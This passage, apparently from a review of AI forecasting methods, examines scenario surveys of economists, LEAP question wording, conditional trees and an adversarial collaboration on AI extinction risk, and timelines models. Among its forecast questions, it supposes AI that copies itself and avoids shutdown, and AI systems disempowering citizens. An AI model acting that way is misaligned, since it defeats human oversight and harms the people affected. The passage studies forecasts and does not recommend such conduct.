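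An exact match would be a coincidence, because medians do not combine the way averages do. Suppose three forecasters each give two scenarios equal weight. Ann forecasts growth of 1% and 3%, Ben 2% and 8%, and Cara 3% and 4%. The median forecasts for the two scenarios are 2% and 4%, which average 3%. But the forecasters' overall forecasts are 2%, 5% and 3.5%, and the median of those is 3.5%. The survey also combines average weights with median forecasts, which is another source of mismatch. Forecasters also tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump by a whole point when one or two people change their minds. This may be why the unemployment forecasts, nearly all of them whole numbers, fit worst.

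The weighted average can also show which disputes matter. If a critic gives rapid progress a 50% chance and reduces the other two weights in proportion, the growth forecast rises from 2.6% to 3.0%. If she instead keeps the economists' weights but accepts the AI experts' 5.3% for growth in the rapid scenario, it rises to 2.8%. If she does both, it rises to 3.9%, an increase about twice the sum of the two separate increases.

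The 50% weight makes the difference large, but few economists consider rapid progress that likely. Only a quarter gave it a probability of 20% or more. Raising its weight from 14% to 20% adds only 0.06 percentage points to growth, whereas accepting the AI experts' growth forecast adds 0.25. Among those surveyed, then, disagreement about how rapid progress would affect the economy matters more than disagreement about how likely it is.

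### Capabilities or their effects

Karger and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a more thorough method. They were responding to the economist Tom Cunningham, who had reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, an optimist and a pessimist would predict similar growth if they expected the same AI systems.

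To test this, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's percentiles. They had full distributions only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they used these to work out each person's implied distribution for the other two scenarios combined. They then pooled the distributions and applied the law of total variance twice, once to split the variance by scenario and once to split it by forecaster.

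| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

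For growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of each capability scenario accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will occur. The method can also give the opposite result. In a hypothetical example in the paper, two forecasters roughly agree on growth in each scenario but give rapid progress probabilities of 40% and 10%. Disagreement about which scenario will occur then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

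Comparing the groups also supports the finding. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, and the AI experts gave it 62%. But for 2050 under the rapid scenario, the economists forecast 3.5% growth and the AI experts forecast 5.3%.

One reason to treat the result with some caution is that two people who accept the "rapid" label may still imagine different AI capabilities. Both may imagine superhuman AI programmers, but one may expect clumsy robots and the other excellent ones. The analysis would count their disagreement as economic even though it is about AI. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and found that most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They conclude that this problem is probably small.

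Combining the slow and moderate scenarios creates a similar problem, though a rough calculation suggests it is small. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, and the combined category hides that disagreement. The median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If half of the economists gave slow progress a 16.8% probability and the other half gave it 60% (the survey's quartiles), the two halves' growth forecasts would differ by about 0.3 percentage points. That difference would explain about 1% of the total variance, far less than the 16.1% the researchers attribute to disagreement about effects.

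The objection that the survey left out people with more extreme views is harder to dismiss. Cunningham was comparing published forecasts, including those of people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, whereas Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations. They also displayed historical data prominently beside each question, which may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates. Depending on the question, they had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions because no consistent set of beliefs could produce them. Cunningham's account of the public debate and the survey's findings about university economists could both be correct.

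If the survey is right, these scenarios do little to improve economic forecasts. Knowing which one will occur would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth, compared with 36% in the earlier invented example of fast, medium and slow progress. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, while most of the uncertainty is about how quickly companies adopt it, how many new jobs appear and how governments respond. Scenarios based on adoption might be more useful. A future survey could define them by the share of working hours that generative AI assists with, which the economists expected to be 8% in 2030 after slow progress and 24% after rapid progress.

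The scenario exercise exposed a key disagreement, with AI experts and economists holding very different ideas of what advanced AI would do. The direct growth forecasts for 2030 did not reveal this, because they ranged only from 2.4% to 2.5% across the groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and longer project run by the same institute. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years, alongside superforecasters and the public. Most of its questions are probability-first, with precise outcomes that can be checked later. Across all the questions in the report, experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation. Disagreement accounted for a far smaller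 share in the economists' study.

One question in the opening survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, described much as in the economists' study. The average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid scenario 23%. The economists gave 39% and 14%, but the two sets of numbers do not measure the same thing, for reasons that became the subject of a dispute.

Karger and colleagues report that by February 2026, LEAP respondents were assigning higher probabilities to the rapid scenario than participants in the Karger survey, but the two groups' economic forecasts were about the same. One would expect this if beliefs about AI's capabilities have little influence on economic forecasts.

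The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later survey that asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, instead of whether it would arrive by 2030. This distinguishes people who expect it in 2032 from people who expect it in 2080, even though both would give nearly the same answer about 2030.

The survey of June and July 2026 asked what benefits AI might bring if each scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the median expert's answers.

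| Outcome | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

If progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. For poorer countries, the median forecast was growth near 6%, a much smaller gain because they grew about that fast in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

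The 5% is well above the 3.5% that economists forecast for the United States, and close to the AI experts' 5.3%. LEAP's experts include many people who are not economists, and the question also covered other countries, so the higher figure doesn't show that expectations rose. It is consistent with the earlier finding that forecasts for the rapid scenario depend heavily on who makes them.

In their explanations, forecasters again cited obstacles outside AI. Many doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from malaria or tuberculosis in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Across most groups and scenarios, forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040.

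### When a share of panelists looks like a probability

LEAP's opening survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The report presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario, though the survey had not asked experts how likely it was.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal calculated how much the two can differ.

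Suppose, in an example along titotal's lines, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what counts as rapid. She should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The answer equals the probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

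The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The expert in the example will see a share of either 90% or 20%. If the penalty is the square of her error, she should answer 36%, the probability-weighted average of the two. If the penalty is the size of her error, she should answer 20%, because that is right 77% of the time. LEAP used squared error, but titotal doubted that anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread it, and a footnote in the report described a different question from the one the panel had answered.

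The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, defended the question itself. He told titotal that asking about the panel's future verdict allows the institute to score and reward accuracy, whereas nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". Even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can make a useful prediction about what his colleagues will say. Karger added that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error does not undermine the rest of the report.

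The defence is reasonable for scoring, but the answers still do not show what the experts believed. One expert may expect a 50% share because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because he thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel for the institute to score. The economists' study asked for probabilities instead of shares, but it still made a panel of experts the judge, so a participant who distrusted such panels might have adjusted her answer.

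### How slow is slow?

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, plan and book a family holiday, and make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher. The survey offered no scenario in which progress stalls. Bouchard thought the slow scenario had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming true, and pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

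An expert who shares this view has to choose "slow", along with colleagues who think that description is about right. The list may also influence her before she chooses. In the experiments on fault trees, people failed to notice missing branches, and an expert who reads three descriptions of progress may likewise give too little thought to stagnation. Calling the least ambitious description "slow" also suggests that it is the pessimistic end of the reasonable range.

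Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that experts could take "best matching" to include futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. He said the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and worsened the answers. He also noted that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. He agreed that the report should say "best matching" whenever it gave the results.

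Events since then have made the software part of the slow scenario look modest. On METR's tasks, AI models went from hours-long to week-long work in 2026, which is nearer to the moderate scenario's five-day jobs. However, METR's threshold is a 50% success rate, while the moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all such jobs. Progress in software also doesn't settle how well robots will do, which Bouchard doubted most. If AI is excellent at programming but robots remain clumsy, none of the three scenarios fits well, and each expert has to decide alone how much weight to give each ability.

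The missing scenario affects conditional forecasts as well as weights. If one economist takes "slow" to mean the description as written and another takes it to include a complete stall, they may give different growth forecasts for the slow scenario even though they agree about how AI affects growth. Bouchard recommended adding a fourth scenario in which AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2025. This would separate the two readings of "slow". It would also provide a cleaner baseline for estimating how many jobs AI eliminates, since the researchers currently have to assume that AI has little effect in the slow scenario.

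### Direct questions depend on wording too

The best-known survey that asked experts for dates without using scenarios produced answers at least as hard to interpret as scenario-based forecasts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and others concerned the "full automation of labour". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date was 2047 for machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation.

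Part of the 69-year gap may reflect a real difference between the questions. Sarma and colleagues at RAND take full automation to require that someone build the machines and that companies deploy them. Bouchard thinks the change from "tasks" to "occupations" is mostly one of wording. If both questions are about what machines could do, the answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. Murphy thinks it is debatable whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Respondents may have pictured separate skills when they read "tasks" and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupations".

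Sarma and colleagues report that wording the same definition differently can move the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. The largest effect Bouchard cites comes from a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute itself, on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Murphy regards this as a special difficulty with very small probabilities, which people rarely have to express. A question about whether AI will reach a given level by 2030 should be less vulnerable, but measuring how much less would require asking it in more than one way.

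Answers are easier to interpret when a question is repeated with the same wording. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. If the wording biases answers by a similar amount each time, most of the bias cancels out when the surveys are compared. The surveys are therefore better evidence of researchers' shift toward earlier dates than of any particular date. LEAP's monthly surveys have the same advantage when they repeat a question, and Murphy says they also include experiments that vary the wording.

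## Studies that use conditional questions to trace disagreement about AI risk

In the surveys of economists and LEAP's experts, researchers chose the scenarios and participants gave the forecasts. In two other projects, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to find the conditions themselves. Both projects concerned the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100, one of the most disputed forecasts about AI. One interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds. The other brought together people with opposing views for two months to look for the cruxes of their disagreement. If breaking a forecast into conditions brings people closer to agreement, it should have done so in these projects.

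### Building a conditional tree

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events that would make a distant outcome more or less likely. Each event is a *node*, and the forecaster says how much her estimate of the outcome would change if the event happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to human extinction caused by AI before 2100. It counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

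The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction. They then looked for an event, usually by 2030, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. After giving their new estimate, they imagined that the event had happened and looked for a further sign around 2050, then another around 2070. The researchers soon let interviewees choose their own years, because these dates did not suit people who expected powerful AI sooner.

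Most of the answers were too vague to score, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One was about "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. The answer is "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country take any of several actions, such as imposing an asset freeze that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

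Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers to help choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, rating 13 of the 75 in detail. Eleven experts each rated a random selection from most of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

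### Measuring how informative a question is

An informative question is one whose answer the forecaster expects to change her estimate. A shocking event counts for little if she thinks it almost impossible, and a likely event counts for nothing if it would leave her estimate where it was. McCaslin and colleagues measure the share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is the *entropy*

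H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when she gives the event a 50% chance. If U is the final outcome and C is the event in the question, the informativeness of the question is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

An irrelevant question scores 0%, and a question that revealed whether U would happen scores 100%.

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if disempowerment happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the 0.1% risk lies in futures where disempowerment happens first. If it doesn't happen, the extinction estimate falls to about 0.05%.

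| | Probability | Chance of extinction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 0.1% | 0.0114 |
| Event happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4690 |
| Event doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0062 |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.005 × 0.4690 + 0.995 × 0.0062, or about 0.0085. That is 25% less than before, so the question scores 25% for this forecaster.

The average across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, the highest for any question due by 2030, but it depends almost entirely on this one person's answer. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. They thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but three of them would not have changed their estimate of extinction at all. The same person's answer is also why the group would on average become 13 times as worried if the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because an outlier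 among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep the answer, but the ranking could change a good deal with a larger group.

### Better questions than the popular ones

The researchers compared the 13 tree questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a prediction market, such as whether AI would pass a demanding Turing test or make films. Nine of the tree questions scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

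The advantage for 2030 does not depend only on the outlier, since leaving out that person's answer on administrative disempowerment reduces the ratio by about a third. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the researchers had screened most of the tree questions for informativeness, partly using ratings from the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for popularity. People often forecast questions because the subject interests them, not because the answer would tell them something about extinction.

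The best tree question, which asks whether AI accidentally kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively, would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by only 6.3% on average. These scores also depend on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own estimates. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking those predictions when questions start to come due in 2030.

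The study also suggests that outsiders are poor at guessing other people's cruxes. To save the experts' time, colleagues who knew their views well did the initial screening. As a check, the researchers included a randomly chosen question that had done badly in the screening, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own. The experts found it the second most informative of the 2030 questions. Interviewing each side directly therefore seems worthwhile, but it takes a lot of time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using fewer questions per interview, or having language models help to write and filter the questions.

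### When the same event moves people in opposite directions

Learning the answer to a question can change both groups' forecasts and still widen the disagreement between them. One question was whether, by 2070, there would be no AI system that was both highly capable and *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intend. This was the experts' most informative question. If the answer were yes, they would on average multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there might be no AGI at all. The experts seem to have pictured a world with dangerous AGI.

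The wording of a conditional forecast can also change its direction. On average, experts said that administrative disempowerment would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred found this surprising because such a "warning shot" might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of harm might not provoke much response.

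The institute's other project asked about *escalating warning shots*, in which AI causes two disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. When worried participants considered this for about ten minutes, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. They later answered a more carefully worded version, on which the researchers expected them to spend about an hour, and the medians were 17% and 23%. The extra time, the new wording or both led participants to treat the disasters as a sign of lower risk rather than higher risk. A model that used the first estimates would have had the effect in the wrong direction, judging by the later ones.

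### Two months of argument

That second project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people argued about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers wanted to know why experts and superforecasters still disagreed so much after the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Critics had suggested that the tournament's participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments.

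The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. For the "concerned" group, the researchers chose 11 people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group's members.

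Participants debated in an online forum and held a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's views, and then they looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
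| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. The sceptics' arguments explain little of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

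Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed over the same point. Two people who break the future into steps in such different ways may understand each other's individual arguments and still fail to address each other's position.

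Limited movement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Rosenberg and colleagues also selected people whose views were far apart, so their result is little evidence of how people with moderate views would respond.

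### The cruxes they found

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The groups answered 33 of them as quick questions and another four in more depth. For each one, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen. The table lists the medians for six of the questions, with the concerned group first.

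| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
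| War between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Alignment problem solved | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| Government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

The best crux for bringing sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Concerned participants would become less worried if years passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

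The last row shows that a large disagreement need not be a crux. The groups were 70 points apart on whether a government would require testing, the largest gap on any of the 37 questions, yet the answer would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. Neither would learning whether US economic growth averaged more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, which many people treat as an important sign of how AI is developing.

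For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would mean surprising new evidence had appeared. If so, the question is a proxy for evidence that nobody has yet described, so it is not much use to someone who wants to know what to watch for.

### Why one question closes so little of the gap

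No answer to any of the 37 questions would make the two groups' medians meet. The sceptics' median never rises above 1.3%, and the concerned group's never falls below 2%. The groups would come closest if someone solved the alignment problem, which would put them at 0.1% and 2%. But both groups gave this only a 5% chance, and if it doesn't happen, their medians would remain nearly 24 percentage points apart.

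There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that two people agree that a crux has probability p. Call their present estimates of catastrophe a and b, their estimates if the crux happens a₁ and b₁, and their estimates if it doesn't a₀ and b₀. By the law of total probability, each person's present estimate is the weighted average of her two conditional ones, so

p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

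If people agree on how likely a crux is, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be the same on average after the answer as it is today, however informative the answer is. One answer may narrow the gap, but the other must then widen it by enough to cancel this out on average.

Resolving a crux can be expected to close the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both give extinction a 90% chance if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than a 1% chance if it doesn't. But Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance of happening, while Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Once they know in 2030 whether it happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

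The institute argues in its summary that if a question existed that would greatly reduce a large disagreement, the parties would already disagree less. The hypothetical Alice and Bob are a counterexample, but the real participants were not much like them. The groups disagreed about how likely some of the events were, but they disagreed more about what those events would mean for the risk. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would still be 25 times the median sceptic's.

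### If they still disagree in 2030

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the groups may well disagree almost as much then as they did in 2023. Both said in advance that most individual answers would change their estimates only a little, so continued disagreement would not by itself show that either group was ignoring the evidence.

Several answers together might change forecasts more than a single answer does. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, but McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four tree questions due by 2030 or 2050. If all four dangerous events happened, the superforecasters' average risk estimate would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. So some sceptics' estimates could come fairly close to the experts' initial estimates, but only after a series of events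 that the sceptics considered unlikely.

Thinking through the scenarios may have raised the superforecasters' average starting estimate, which was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. One of the seven had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the scenarios or news about AI caused the change. Tetlock's experts on Canada also raised their estimates after exploring many branches. In this study, the researchers made each person's probabilities for the 16 combinations add up to 100%, but that does not rule out the same effect.

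Much of the remaining disagreement concerns events after 2030. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics spread that risk over many centuries, so an uneventful 2030 would do little to distinguish the two views.

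The dispute is about more than timing, since these long-range questions also covered a wider range of harms. It is also about more than whether a few people would survive, since the concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. None of the 37 questions directly tests the judgment of which reference class to use.

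One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that sceptics can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it in several steps. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In the second commenter's view, if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that the argument is not good enough. The sceptics' records deserve some weight, but they come mostly from geopolitical questions about events no more than two years ahead. The researchers had also chosen these sceptics for their low estimates.

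The 2030 answers will show how accurate each group was on the near-term questions. The concerned group's median forecast for convincing evidence of misaligned AI was 40%, and the sceptics' was 1%, so one group will score much better on that question even if nobody's view of 2100 changes. The institute acknowledges that it is unclear how much accuracy on near-term questions should increase trust in a group's estimate for 2100.

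### The AI Pathways workshop

Another way to handle disagreement is to put people with different expertise in the same team and ask them for forecasts that a government could use. Metaculus tried this in 2023 at AI Pathways, a two-day workshop it organised with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. About 20 people took part, including AI specialists, policy experts and professional forecasters.

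The organisers first described four possible states of the world in 2030, based on how quickly AI would advance, whether one actor or several would lead, and whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete. Experts listed developments that might push the world towards each state. The organisers used the 20 or so most important developments to derive possible US government policies and agreements between laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Mixed teams, each with at least one professional forecaster, then gave probabilities.

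The organisers had to define some vague terms so that the questions could be scored. A "moderate catastrophe", for example, was a disaster or series of disasters within 30 days that led a senior leader from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. An actor counted as at the forefront of transformative AI if it had carried out a training run using at least about a tenth of the computing power used to train the first such system.

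One comparison concerned how policies on AI hardware would affect the number of actors at the forefront in 2030. The median forecast of the chance that there would be more than ten was 51% under one condition and 68% under the other. Only five or six people answered the average question, so one person's answer could account for a 17-point difference, even though a difference that size seems large enough to matter to a government. Suppose five forecasters say 40%, 45%, 51%, 68% and 70%. If the second changes her answer to 75%, the median rises from 51% to 68%. Metaculus itself warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

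The scenarios were much more detailed than the forecasts. In one team's story, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries with a mixture of real and faked material. An Interpol investigation exposes the scheme, and the outcry leads the United States to promote a treaty banning very large training runs. China signs in return for access to computing power. The story shows policymakers how a pause might come about and some of what a treaty would need, such as chips that governments can track and shut down remotely. But, like any detailed storyline, it is far less likely than the outcome it leads to.

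The workshop also provides little evidence about whether scenarios improve forecasts. The teams worked from the same four scenarios, and Metaculus reported no forecasts from a comparable group that had gone straight to the questions. The published medians also hide the kind of disagreement Rosenberg and colleagues were trying to find. A median of 51% could come from five people who all think the chance is about even, or from two who expect more than ten actors, two who don't and one who is unsure. A government choosing a hardware policy would want to know which of these it was, because in the second case it could look for the evidence that divides the forecasters.

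## Quantitative models of AI timelines and how their assumptions drive the results

Unlike a panel's median, a *timelines model* shows forecasters' reasoning as equations, which other people can check and change. Such a model usually combines a measure of AI progress, an equation for how fast that measure grows, and a threshold that stands for the outcome, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming. The forecast is the date when the measure reaches the threshold.

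The forecaster turns this date into a distribution by replacing each uncertain number with a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the date, and repeats the process thousands of times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*). If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the threshold by 2030, the model's probability for 2030 is 30%. Each run is a small scenario, and the ranges determine how much weight each kind of scenario gets. But the ranges usually cover only the numbers, so every run uses the same equation unless the forecaster supplies several.

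### Models anchored to the human brain

Early forecasters asked when computers would match the brain's processing power. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) traces this method to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 revised the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the human brain. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so Cotra counted algorithmic progress as if it were extra computation. Forecasters call the adjusted total *effective compute*. Her median date for having enough of it to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

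A hypothetical example shows which inputs dominate a model of this kind. Suppose training such a system takes a trillion times today's effective compute, or 12 factors of ten. Reaching that level would take 30 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 20 years if it grows fourfold. A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only about two years, but the error could be many factors of ten because nobody has trained a system comparable to a brain.

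Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) estimated the training requirement in the same way and added a feedback loop. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In his model, automation speeds up research, which makes software more efficient, and this raises effective compute and allows more automation. The model also includes diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking more research than the last.

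Davidson's own settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, putting the newer figures into his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new inputs alone move the forecast about ten years earlier. Researchers can measure how fast computing power and algorithms improve, so new data could correct the forecast.

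Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, built on the same approach in its GATE model (2025), which lets users change the assumptions and see the effect. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. Users who disagree about growth rates can enter their own, but if they doubt that the brain is a good guide to the training requirement, they can only replace one guess at that requirement with another.

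### From 12 hours to 2,000

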